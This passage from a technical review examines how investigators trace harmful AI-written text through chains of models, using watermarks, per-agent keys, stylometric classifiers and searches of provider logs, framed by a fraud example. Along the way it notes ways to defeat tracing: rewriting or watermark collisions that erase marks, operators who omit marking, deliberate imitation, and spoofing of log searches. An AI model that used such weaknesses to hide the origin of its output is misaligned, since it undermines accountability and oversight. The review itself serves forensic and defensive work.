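Information theory gives an idea of how much text an identifier would need after heavy rewriting. Suppose every token carries its bit correctly at first and a rewriter leaves 30% of the signal, as in the earlier example. The other 70% of the bits become coin tosses, and half of those come out wrong, so the error rate is 35%. The 127-bit codewords guarantee recovery from at most 17 wrong bits, or 13%. At an error rate p, even the best possible code conveys no more than

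1 + p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits per token, which is 0.066 for p = 0.35. A 24-bit number would then need at least 24 / 0.066, or about 360 tokens. A yes-or-no watermark of the same strength would reach z = 4 after about 180.

An identifier can be based on a model's internal activity rather than its choice of words. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) pushed the internal activity of each copy of a model in a different random direction, then recovered that direction by running the text through the model again. This worked almost perfectly for two copies of Llama-3.1-8B but became harder with more copies. The investigator also needs access to the model's internals. The main paraphrasing test measured only whether a machine had written the text, not which copy had written it.

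*AgentMark* (2026) puts the identifier in an agent's planning decisions. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) points out that renaming a tool can break marks of this kind. It marks groups of similar actions instead, which raised detection under rewriting from 5–17% to 49–66%. An investigator needs a record of what the agent did to read such a mark, and D's post doesn't provide one.

### Testing a thousand keys

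Giving every agent its own key creates a statistical problem, because the investigator may have to try all the keys. At z = 4 a single test wrongly flags about 3.2 innocent texts in 100,000. If 1,000 agents have keys and the tests are independent, the chance that an innocent text matches at least one key is

1 − (1 − 0.000032)^1000 ≈ 3%.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same search would produce about ten false matches for every innocent text.

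The investigator can compensate with a stricter threshold. Each test has to reach z = 5.4 to bring the false-positive rate for the whole search back to about 3 in 100,000. The amount of text needed rises with the square of z, so the stricter threshold requires about 83% more text. The rewritten text in the earlier example would need about 2,000 tokens instead of 1,100.

Gumma and colleagues ran a version of this search with 100 keys. They generated 500 documents with each key and tested every document against all 100. The right key matched 99.5% of the time and a wrong key 1.07% of the time, close to the intended 1%. But with 99 wrong keys to test, each document matched about one of them on average.

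SemField's scores leave little room for a stricter threshold. After Qwen3.8-27B rewrote the documents, SemField-PL's scores averaged between 3.2 and 3.4, depending on which model wrote the originals. Even the untouched documents from OPT-1.3B averaged 4.6, below a threshold of 5.4.

The false matches may not be independent either. Under Gumma and colleagues' theory, a randomly chosen key should give 1% of innocent texts a SemField score above 2.33. In their tests, the cut-off for that 1% was about 2.56. The theory averages over many possible keys, but an investigator applies one fixed key to many texts. Texts with similar embeddings get similar scores under the same key, so if one innocent message about bank transfers matches an agent's key by chance, others on that subject are more likely to match it too.

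### Implicit Execution Tracing

Implicit Execution Tracing, a method from Nian and colleagues, uses a separate key for each agent to identify which agent wrote each part of a text. It is designed for an auditor who has only the final text and a registry of each agent's key and tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

While an agent writes, its key and the preceding token determine a shuffled order of the vocabulary. The software slightly raises or lowers each token's score according to its place in that order, and the model then draws the next token as usual. On 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school mathematics problems, this did not significantly change the answers.

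The auditor's software later works back from the text:

1. For each token and each registered agent, it calculates how far that agent's key would have raised or lowered the token's score.
2. It averages these values over a window of 64 tokens, which it moves along the text 16 tokens at a time.
3. At each position it subtracts the second-highest agent's average from the highest. The difference is the margin.
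4. It keeps a running total of how far the margin departs from its mean. Where the total is furthest from zero, and beyond a set threshold, it marks a change of agent.
5. It assigns each segment between two changes to the agent with the strongest signal there.

For example, suppose agent A's tokens average 0.4 under A's key and zero under agent C's, and the reverse holds for C's tokens. The margin is 0.4 while the window is inside A's part, falls to zero when the window covers equal amounts of both parts, and rises again as the window moves into C's part. Step 4, known as change-point detection, looks for these shifts.

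Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations among four, five or six agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B. It assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Ordinary green-list or Unigram watermarks, with a separate key for each agent and the same procedure for finding segments, gave accuracies of 74% to 84%. A statistical model that used no watermark and compared the text with samples of each agent's writing reached 73% to 77%. The specially designed signal improved accuracy, but much of that accuracy was achievable without it.

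The next test was to find which agent had caused a failure, using transcripts from the Who&When benchmark. With the agents' names removed, which left little basis for naming anyone, three existing methods were right at most 4% of the time. After Implicit Execution Tracing restored the names, they were right between 21% and 25% of the time. On complete transcripts they were right between 35% and 54% of the time, so even with perfect tracing they would often have failed to find the responsible agent.

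A large registry may be less of a problem here than in the thousand-key search, because the software compares agents with one another and picks the best match. When Nian and colleagues added eight keys for uninvolved agents, accuracy with four real agents fell only from 86.3% to 86.0%, but they did not test hundreds of extra keys. The procedure also assigns every segment to a registered agent, even if a person or an unregistered agent wrote it, unless the auditor adds a threshold for rejecting weak matches.

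Nian and colleagues tested only mild alterations. Besides the round trips through French and Chinese described earlier, they cut the end off texts or replaced 10% of the segments with unmarked text. None of these changes reduced token accuracy by more than 5.6%. But the researchers gave the software the true boundaries between agents, so it only had to choose among four names for each segment. That takes much less signal than exceeding a strict threshold, which may be why the losses were much smaller than those Liang and colleagues found for ordinary token watermarks. Nian and colleagues did not test paraphrasing by a language model, and they say that heavier rewriting progressively erodes the signal.

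The method also assumes that each agent's words form continuous stretches of the final text. In the experiments, the agents' contributions appeared side by side with their wording intact. In the fraud example, model C rewrote everything it received, so D's post is a single segment in C's words, and it is shorter than one 64-token window. Even a perfect result would identify only C and miss A.

Finally, the method requires every agent to apply its own key honestly. Nian and colleagues place deliberate removal or forgery of marks outside its scope. The method may suit a company auditing its own agents, or several cooperating companies, but an operator running a fraud can leave out the marking software.

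### Marks that point to the wrong model

When the origin model and the rewriter both watermark their output, the two marks compete. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Overlap*, call this a watermark collision. They had Llama-2-13B write texts with a green-list watermark and then paraphrase them, either without adding a watermark or with a different one. The original watermark used δ = 2, the setting from the earlier examples, and the test caught 99.9% of these texts before paraphrasing. The table shows the share it caught afterwards, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Weak watermarks use δ = 2 and strong ones use δ = 5.

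| Rewriter's watermark | Original mark detected | Rewriter's mark detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | – |
| Weak green list | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Weak Unigram | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| Strong green list | 4.1% | 97.4% |
| Strong Unigram | 6.2% | 99.9% |

If the rewriter's watermark is strong, the investigator will nearly always identify the rewriter and almost never the origin model. If both models use weak green-list watermarks, a test may well detect neither. A watermarked rewriter damages the original watermark more than ordinary paraphrasing does, because its own watermark also affects which of the original words survive. When each list covers half the vocabulary, about half of the original green tokens are red under the rewriter's key, and the rewriter tends to avoid them.

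Translation into French and back gave a similar result. The test detected 44.8% of the original marks when the translator added none of its own, and 28.5% when it added a strong green-list mark. In a few cases the original mark became slightly easier to detect after a collision. Luo and colleagues think the two watermarks sometimes favoured similar words. They treat these cases as failures because the investigator can no longer tell whose mark is in the text.

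They also found that a weak mark is hard to add to text that already has one, and suggest using this difficulty to detect marks without knowing the key. Their evidence is thin because the 99.9% success rate they compare against comes from a model writing freely. A paraphraser has fewer words to choose from and might struggle to mark any text. All the watermarks they tested work by changing token scores, so the results don't show how a sentence-level mark like SemField's would fare against a rewriter with its own mark.

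Some rewriters add a watermark on purpose. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* studies a procedure that splits an existing text, written by a person or another model, into pieces and has a language model paraphrase each one with a watermark. If C worked this way, an investigator who found a match with C's key would at least know which company to ask about what C received.

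A watermark that survives rewriting can also lead investigators to wrongly blame the origin model. If model A writes "never send your PIN by text" and an intermediary deletes "never", the sentence's embedding may change very little, and a semantic watermark could still identify A as the source of the dangerous advice. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) addresses this by pairing watermarks so that an investigator can check for tampering as well as origin.

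## Recognising a model by its writing habits

A classifier can learn a model's writing habits from samples and use them to recognise its text, even if the model has no watermark. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive attribution because it works on ordinary output and needs nothing from the model's provider.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, argue that knowing a machine wrote a harmful text often isn't enough, because an investigation may need to identify the particular model or provider. Investigators can easily get samples of a model's writing, even after the harm has come to light, by prompting a commercial model through its public interface or running an open-weight model locally. However, testing is the only way to find a source classifier's error rate, and the result holds only for texts like those in the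 test.

### Building a source classifier

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a list of candidate models.
2. They give every model the same prompts. Otherwise the classifier might learn that one model wrote about cooking and another about tax.
3. They convert each response into numbers, called features.
4. They train a classifier on most of the responses and test it on the rest.

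Modarres and colleagues put 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. They measured four kinds of feature:

- Layout: 25 measurements, such as the number of paragraphs, headings and commas.
- Grammar and vocabulary: for example, the share of pronouns, the range of words and the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.
- Word choice: the frequency of up to 10,000 words, word pairs and short sequences of letters, with less weight for those that most texts share.
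- Meaning: an embedding of the whole response, made up of 1,536 numbers.

Their main classifier uses logistic regression, which gives each model k a score:

s_k = b_k + w_k1·x_1 + w_k2·x_2 + …

The x values are the features, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If Claude writes "based on" more often than the other models do, that phrase gets a positive weight for Claude. The estimated probability that model k wrote the text is e^(s_k) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all models j. The classifier picks the model with the highest probability.

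The researchers trained the classifier on responses to four fifths of the prompts and tested it on responses to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every prompt had been used for testing. They kept all the responses to a prompt together, so the classifier was never tested on a prompt it had seen in training. With eight candidates, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Ko and colleagues' classifier, ATLAS, works differently. It adapts a copy of a language model to each candidate's writing and compares how well the copies predict the disputed text. In simplified form, candidate k's score for one token is the product, over all rivals j, of

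min(p_k / p_j, 1),

where p_k is the probability that k's copy gives to the token. Suppose the next word is "certainly", and the copies for GPT, Gemini and Claude give it probabilities of 4%, 2% and 1%. GPT scores 1, Gemini scores 0.5 and Claude scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. ATLAS averages these scores over the text and names the candidate with the highest average. The cap of 1 stops a few unusual words from deciding the result.

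### What survives a rewrite

For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned an embedding model to identify which chat model wrote each response. It was right for 97.1% of the held-out responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

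To find out which habits mattered, the researchers altered the responses and retrained the classifier. When they removed punctuation and put the words in random order, it was still right 88.9% of the time, so word choice provides much of the evidence. When they shuffled the letters, accuracy fell to 39.1%. Formatting was also informative, since accuracy was 73.1% when they kept only headings, lists, bold type and similar elements.

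Sun and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses. Classifiers trained on the rewritten text were right 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after a one-paragraph summary. They infer that the models differ in content as well as wording. A language model that compared the responses described ChatGPT's as detailed and rich in background, and Claude's as concise and limited to the main points. Summarising removes many of these differences while translation keeps them, which fits the lower figure for summaries.

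However, a paraphrase or translation can also preserve a text's length, paragraphs and lists. The experiments by Modarres and colleagues help separate these features from content. They also used GPT-4o mini, and told it to keep the length and broad layout of each response. In a separate step, they removed surface cues by deleting up to 15 words from each end of a response and stripping out formatting, capital letters and punctuation. The table shows how often the classifier identified the right model.

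| Features | Untouched | Surface cues removed | Fully paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Word choice | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Meaning | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All combined | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Paraphrasing hardly affected the layout evidence, so some of the evidence that survives a paraphrase comes from layout. This probably explains part of Sun and colleagues' results too. After both treatments, classification using the combined features was still correct more than four times as often as guessing, but it was wrong for 44% of the texts.

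Accuracy also depended on the candidate models' task. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It identified the right model for 84.7% of explanations, 95.3% of arguments and advice, and 87.8% of creative pieces. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the models rewrote a supplied passage and 39.4% when they combined several source notes. These tasks leave less room for a model's habits to appear. Ko and colleagues report similarly low accuracy for seven models that revised and continued human writing. The most accurate method, ATLAS, was right 41.9% of the time, and none of the nine others reached 33%.

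Models B and C in the fraud example do this kind of work, so an investigator may struggle to identify even C, whose words are in the post. Some models are easier to recognise than others. The classifier recognised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75% of its rewrites and GPT-4.1 in 12.5%, although each figure comes from only 40 prompts.

### Related models, short texts and other languages

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues compared six pairs of Llama models, where guessing would be right half the time. Using the combined features, they identified the correct model for 61% to 72% of untouched responses, but for only 55% to 60% after paraphrasing and the removal of surface cues. Accuracy varied widely in other families. On untouched text, it was 62.3% for the two smallest Qwen models tested, 79.4% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, and 94.4% for two releases of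 Mistral Small.

Short texts give much weaker results. Modarres and colleagues applied both treatments to responses of at least 400 words, then showed the classifier only part of each one. It chose the right model out of eight about 22% of the time with 50 words from the beginning or middle, 27% with the last 50 words, and about 50% with the full response. D's post is shorter than these excerpts, since its 50 tokens make up fewer than 50 words.

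Changing the language lowers accuracy mainly when the classifier has not been trained on the new one. Modarres and colleagues translated their prompts into Persian and Chinese and had the models answer in those languages. Classifiers trained and tested in the same language correctly classified 86.4% of the Persian responses and 83.6% of the Chinese ones. A classifier trained on English correctly classified 34.8% and 39.0%.

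La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, found the same pattern in 18 languages. Their classifiers assigned news articles to one of seven models or to a human author. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false attributions, and guessing would score about 0.125. The best score was 0.93 after training on all 18 languages, 0.68 after training on Russian alone, and 0.43 after training on English alone. La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian's many word endings teach a classifier patterns that carry over better to other languages. The seven models are old and include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

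More text doesn't make classifiers reliable across languages. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on 928 machine-written books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. Several methods that worked well within one language scored close to zero in most tests on another.

In all three studies, the candidate models wrote directly in the language of the test. In the fraud example, model B wrote the Spanish, so samples of A's own Spanish would be a poor guide. An investigator would do better to collect English drafts from each suspect, have likely translators put them into Spanish, and train on the translations. Sun and colleagues did the equivalent for Chinese, and their 91.8% shows what is possible when the investigator knows which translator was used.

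### Why the studies disagree

Paraphrasing cost Sun and colleagues' classifier 6 percentage points, Modarres and colleagues' about 10, and Armstrong's word-based classifier 46.

| Study | Candidates | Untouched | Paraphrased | Hardest rewrite tested | Training included rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5 | 97.1% | 91.4% | 58.1% (summary) | Yes |
| Modarres and colleagues | 8 | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% (paraphrase, surface cues removed) | Apparently |
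| Armstrong | 7 | 98.7% | 53.1% | 29.0% (company-filing style) | No |

Most of the disagreement seems to come from what the classifiers were trained on. Armstrong's main classifier had seen only untouched text. Sun and colleagues trained on rewritten responses. Modarres and colleagues don't state outright that they did too, but the method they describe implies it. The Armstrong classifier that used sequences of letters was right for only 51.0% of paraphrases without training on rewrites, but reached more than 99% with it.

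Without that preparation, accuracy depends heavily on the choice of features. After the style rewrite, the letter-based classifier was right 49.0% of the time, well above the word-based one. A fine-tuned neural network was right only 9.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The rewriters also had different instructions. Modarres and colleagues asked for a faithful paraphrase of about the same length. Armstrong's style rewrite pushed every text towards the same register, which would tend to hide differences between the models.

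The gap in accuracy on untouched text probably has more to do with the samples. Modarres and colleagues had about 640 training responses per model, compared with 10,000 for Sun and colleagues. Sun and colleagues' logistic regression on words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time, close to the 81.4% Modarres and colleagues got with a similar method. Armstrong's texts were all about financial risk and came from similar prompts, so there was little variation in subject to obscure the models' habits.

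Text length may also affect accuracy, and it seems to matter more after rewriting. Sun and colleagues' classifier gained little from reading more than 256 tokens of untouched text. In tests by Modarres and colleagues, accuracy on heavily rewritten text kept rising with length, up to the full response.

An investigator can therefore expect results near the top of these ranges only by reproducing the rewriting that took place. That is feasible for one known intermediary. If ten translators and ten summarisers are plausible, each sample requires 100 combinations, and more if any model rewrote the text repeatedly. However, Armstrong's letter-based classifier was right more than 99% of the time on three of the four kinds of rewriting left out of its training. The exception was the style rewrite, and all four kinds came from the same experimental set-up.

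### Models missing from the list

Most of these experiments use closed-set attribution, which assumes that one of the candidate models wrote the text. The classifier must pick a candidate even if the real source isn't on the list. Sun and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, which would have led an investigator who relied on that result to the wrong company.

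Many models write alike, which makes such mistakes more likely. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on text from only GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it text from other models. It attributed most texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo (93.8%), Kimi K2.6 (85.2%) and GLM 5.2 (84.7%) to Claude, and most from DeepSeek-V4-Pro (90.6%) to GPT.

One model may write like another because of distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. ATLAS matched all six known distilled models in the study to the right teacher. Ko and colleagues don't assume that the developers of MiniMax, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek used this method, and a resemblance alone can't prove it. Whatever the cause, a text that looks like Claude's may have come from an open-weight model running on a fraudster's own computer. Adding that model to the list of candidates can help. Modarres and colleagues distinguished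 three distilled models from their teachers with accuracies of 74.6%, 77.9% and 99.6%, against 50% for guessing.

Open-set attribution allows the answer "none of these". Researchers usually set a confidence threshold, and the classifier gives this answer when its confidence falls below it. A higher threshold rejects more texts from unknown models but also more from known ones. Greco and colleagues left one model out of training at a time and found that this generally reduced performance more than a change of genre did. More training data didn't always help. One multilingual classifier became worse at handling unknown models in English, Italian and Chinese, perhaps because it became overconfident about the models it was trained on.

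ATLAS also rejects a text when none of its adapted copies predicts it better than the original language model does. It rejected 68.2% and 74.6% of texts from two models with no reported link to GPT, Claude or Gemini, but at most 0.4% of texts from each of seven recent models, including Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. So the safeguard failed for widely used models that an investigator might well have overlooked.

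Armstrong measured how well a classifier could separate known from unknown sources. For five models outside the training set, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99. When Armstrong removed one of the original seven models from training, the AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on which model was removed. Armstrong reports no test that combined an unknown model with rewriting.

A related test examined how rewriting affects a classifier that may decline to answer. Armstrong's classifier listed every source that remained plausible, at a setting meant to omit the true source only 5% of the time, and named a source only when the list had a single entry. On untouched text, it named a source for 94.7% of all passages and was wrong for 0.4%. After paraphrasing, it named one for only 5.8% and was wrong for 0.3%, so it mostly declined to answer. After the style rewrite, it named one for 54.7% and was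 wrong for 40.8%, so about three quarters of its answers were false. For the worst-affected model, it named the wrong source for 85.7% of passages. Nobody had asked the rewriter to imitate another model, but deliberate imitation could exploit the same weakness.

### New versions and shared accounts

A source classifier also goes out of date. Ko and colleagues trained classifiers to name the model family, using one version from each of five families, and tested them on three later versions. The training set included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the test set included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% on the original versions to 72.0% on the later ones, and ATLAS fell from 99.7% to 84.3%. When the genre and the instructions changed as well, Sun and colleagues' method fell to 65.3% and ATLAS to 74.3%.

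Retraining can repair some of this, but it needs samples from every old model as well as the new one, and the old samples may no longer be available. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When New Generators Arrive*, propose keeping a compact statistical summary of each model's writing and adding new models to the collection. In tests that added one source to a classifier trained on five, F1 was 0.90 for the old sources and 0.80 for the new one. The investigator still has to know that the new model exists and get samples of it, and the version that wrote an old harmful text may no longer be available to sample.

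Even a correct classification identifies only the model, whose habits appear in the output of all its users. If an operator has fine-tuned a private copy, its output might be slightly distinctive. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models on mathematics problems and tried to tell the altered copies from the originals. Using word choice, they were right 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over different strengths of fine-tuning, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is far too low to pick one customer out of thousands. Identifying a commercial model at least tells the investigator which provider to ask for records, but if the operator ran an open-weight model privately, there may be no provider to ask.

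## Searching providers' logs for the original

An output log stores the text as it was before any intermediary changed it, along with the customer's account. An investigator who finds the right entry therefore learns which model wrote the original and which customer asked for it.

If every provider keeps both inputs and outputs, the investigator may not have to match rewritten text. In the fraud example, D posted C's summary word for word, so an exact search of provider C's outputs should find it. The same log entry contains the Spanish translation that C received. An exact search for that translation at provider B finds the entry containing the English draft, and a search for the draft at provider A finds the account that requested it.

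One missing log breaks this chain. If provider B kept no logs, the investigator would have to take the Spanish translation from C's log and search everything model A wrote for an English draft with the same meaning. If provider C kept no logs either, the investigator would have to find the English draft using only the short Spanish summary.

### Searching by meaning

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching by meaning as a defence against paraphrasing. The provider does the work:

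1. It stores every output and converts each one into an embedding.
2. It converts the suspect text in the same way.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between the suspect text y and each stored output s, which is y·s / (|y| |s|). Identical texts score 1.
4. It reports a match if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

The researchers compared embeddings with BM25, a standard search formula that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. In a small test, they stored 3,000 GPT-2 XL answers of about 300 tokens each and used Dipper to heavily reword and reorder them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, BM25 detected 97.8% of the paraphrases, embeddings detected 87.7%, and a green-list watermark detected 55.8%.

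A larger test used stores of 15 million outputs. BM25 detected 97.3% of paraphrases when the stored text resembled books and 80.4% when it resembled Wikipedia articles, compared with 98.3% and 90.0% when each store held only 1 million outputs. BM25 again did better than the embeddings, so the more effective search relied largely on words that Dipper had not changed.

In these figures, a search counts as a success whenever any stored output scores above the threshold, even if it isn't the one Dipper paraphrased. That is good enough for deciding whether a model wrote a text, but an investigator who wants to name an account needs to find the original output.

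Short texts are also harder to match. When Krishna and colleagues searched with only about the first 20 words of each paraphrase, they detected fewer than 25% of the paraphrases. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens, roughly the length of D's post. However, their short queries were excerpts from English paraphrases, which keep more of the original detail than a translated summary does.

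*SEFD* (He, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with newer models. Four models, including GPT-4o mini, answered 1,300 questions, and Dipper paraphrased their answers. The paraphrases were clearly closer to the stored originals than human answers to the same questions were. The paper also notes that when a store is incomplete, a low score may mean either that a person wrote the text or that the model's output was never stored.

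*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that Krishna and colleagues' method worked well after one paraphrase, but its accuracy fell to close to 50% after five. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, gives two possible explanations for such a fall. Five paraphrases may have changed the meaning, or the meaning may have survived in a form the search didn't recognise. A better search would help only in the second case.

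### Merged and summarised text

The closest recent test to a real pipeline comes from PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model combine two scientific papers into one. The model merged the two abstracts, cut the result to about a third of its length, and wrote a new paper from the short abstract and both source papers. In most cases it then merged the new paper with a third source, and sometimes a fourth. Six teams tried to find the sources of 200 such papers in a collection of 100,000.

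The table shows the share of true sources that appeared among the first 10 and the first 100 results.

| Search method | First 10 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best team (words and embeddings combined) | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| BM25 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Embeddings | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Matching numbers only | 17.0% | 22.0% |

The winning team searched with one sentence at a time and combined the results. This worked better than searching with longer passages or the whole paper, probably because a single sentence is more likely to come from a single source.

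Sources from early in the chain were harder to find. For papers with three sources, most teams often found the last one added but neither of the first two, though the winning team could usually trace the first two. An investigator looking for model A has the same difficulty, because A's draft is at the start of the chain.

A fraud investigator should expect worse results than these. Scientific papers are long and full of rare technical terms, which models tend to keep when they rewrite. The organisers also selected papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. They did not apply this selection to a second set, in which one model combined three papers in a single step. BM25's score fell from 0.83 on the main set to 0.57 on the second. A score of 1 means that a true source always came first.

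The competition scored only how highly each system ranked the true sources, and every test paper had sources in the collection, so the results don't show how often a system would name a source for a text that had none. The previous year's competition gives some idea of the risk. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe et al., 2025) reports that simple embedding methods found up to 80% of the reused passages, but only about half of the passages they flagged were correct. Most of the methods did much worse on data from 2015. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes the 2025 task's rewritten paragraphs as unrealistic and relatively easy to detect.

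*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could trace each sentence of a summary or answer back to its source sentences in English and Chinese texts. BM25 found 79% of the source sentences, but only 24% of the sentences it returned were correct. Having a language model check the search results worked better than asking it to read the documents directly, raising Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall F1 score from 9.6 to 51.2 out of 100. That score is still modest, and Zhu and colleagues gave the model the right documents, which an investigator would first have to find.

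Translation is the biggest gap in this evidence. The 2026 chains and the summaries in *TROVE* were each in one language. PAN competitions between 2011 and 2014 included translated passages, but *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that heavily disguised reuse remained difficult throughout. In the fraud example, BM25 would have little to match beyond names and figures. The provider could translate the post into English before searching, which would restore some of the shared words.

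### False matches in a very large log

Suppose a search wrongly matches a suspect text with one in every million unrelated outputs. That sounds strict, but a search of a billion stored outputs would return, on average,

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

innocent candidates. If the provider searches only a time window containing 100,000 outputs, the expected number falls to 0.1. Krishna and colleagues recommend restricting searches by time for this reason. A teacher who suspects cheating, for instance, could search only the days on which students were working on an assignment.

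A window of 100,000 outputs can cover as little as two minutes of a provider's traffic. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT had 2 billion visits a month and assumed one response per visit, which is about 46,000 responses a minute. Searching a whole day's 67 million responses would produce 67 false candidates.

D's post shows only the latest time at which model A could have written the draft, which may be minutes or weeks older than the post. The investigator also may not know which company to ask, and searching a window of 100,000 outputs at each of ten providers brings the expected number of innocent candidates back up to one.

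The error rates in the 2023 tests must be adjusted for a larger log. In the test with 15 million stored outputs, 1% of human texts wrongly matched at least one of them. If the comparisons were independent, that would be about one false match per 1.5 billion comparisons, and with a billion stored outputs the same threshold would wrongly match about half of human texts. The provider could raise the threshold but would then miss more paraphrases.

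Comparisons aren't independent in practice, because many people write about the same things. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a large store will contain many similar outputs on popular topics, but they expect long texts to differ enough to tell apart. Messages about frozen bank accounts are short and similar, so a search for a fraud script could produce far more false matches than expected from the average.

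Guo and colleagues try to separate texts that share a source from texts that merely share a topic. They have a language model calculate how probable the suspect text P is, first on its own and then with a candidate source S in front of it. The score is

log p(P | S) − log p(P),

divided by the number of tokens scored. If P came from S, the model should find the details of P much easier to predict after reading S. In an experiment on 300 pairs of documents, the score for reused passages rose steadily as the researchers put more of the real source back into S. The score for new passages stayed close to zero.

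On pairs from PAN 2025, this method found 97% of the cases of reuse, and 92% of the pairs it flagged were real cases. Guo and colleagues also tested pairs of news articles about the same event, and the method wrongly flagged only 0.125% of them. At that rate, it would flag about one in 1,000 innocent candidates from a first search. That estimate is rough because it is based on just two errors in 1,600 test pairs.

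### What the log should contain

Providers can keep records in several forms, which differ in what an investigator can find and in what a leak would reveal about users.

| Design | Texts a search can find | What a match shows | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Exact copies and rewritten versions | The original wording, which people can read and compare | Everything users sent and received |
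| Hashes | Exact copies only | That the provider recorded the same text | Little, except texts short enough to guess |
| Embeddings | Rewritten versions, with errors | That a stored output had similar content | Sometimes the text itself |
| Chained log | Depends on what each entry contains | That nobody has altered the entry since | The same as its contents |

Logs containing the full text of outputs give the strongest evidence, especially if the provider also stores the inputs. An output that matches the harmful text doesn't prove that the model originated it, because the customer may have pasted in someone else's text and asked for corrections, which the provider could see from the input. If the provider doesn't store inputs, someone could also plant a match. Sadasivan and colleagues report that they could spoof the search and reduce its performance to 0%.

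Storing the text need not be very expensive. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's responses in 2023 would take up about 5 terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that a laptop could search a month's worth in 130 seconds. Another group, He and colleagues, is less optimistic and proposes keeping a smaller store that changes as new texts arrive.

If the provider keeps only a hash of each output, the log takes much less space and hides the text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Hashes could confirm that C wrote D's post, which is an exact copy of C's output, but they couldn't connect the post to A's draft. They also don't hide very short texts well, since anyone with the log can hash likely messages and look for matches.

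A provider can store embeddings instead of text and still search by meaning, but it can't assume that the embeddings are anonymous. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) reconstructed many short texts from their embeddings. With one commercial embedding model, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, so the rates may not apply to longer outputs.

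*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) says that a common defence is to add random noise to the embeddings, though this would presumably also make searches less accurate. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number doesn't help, because anyone can undo it by rescaling the embeddings to a standard length. Embeddings are also weak evidence on their own, because if the provider has deleted the text, nobody can read the original and judge whether the match is real.

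A chained log makes later changes detectable. Each entry has a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code:

code₂ = hash(code₁, entry₂).

If someone alters entry 2, its code changes, and so does every code after it. The provider could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so somebody outside the company needs to hold a recent code for comparison. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the provider wrote it, or that the provider recorded every call. Providers can combine the chain with any of the other designs. If the chain covers only hashes of the texts, the provider can delete a text later without breaking the chain, which is useful where privacy law limits how long a provider may keep users' text.

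### Planting something to search for

All of these searches start with a harmful text and work backwards. Chocron and colleagues instead have the investigator plant canaries in advance. This solves much of the timing problem, because the investigator knows when the agent read them.

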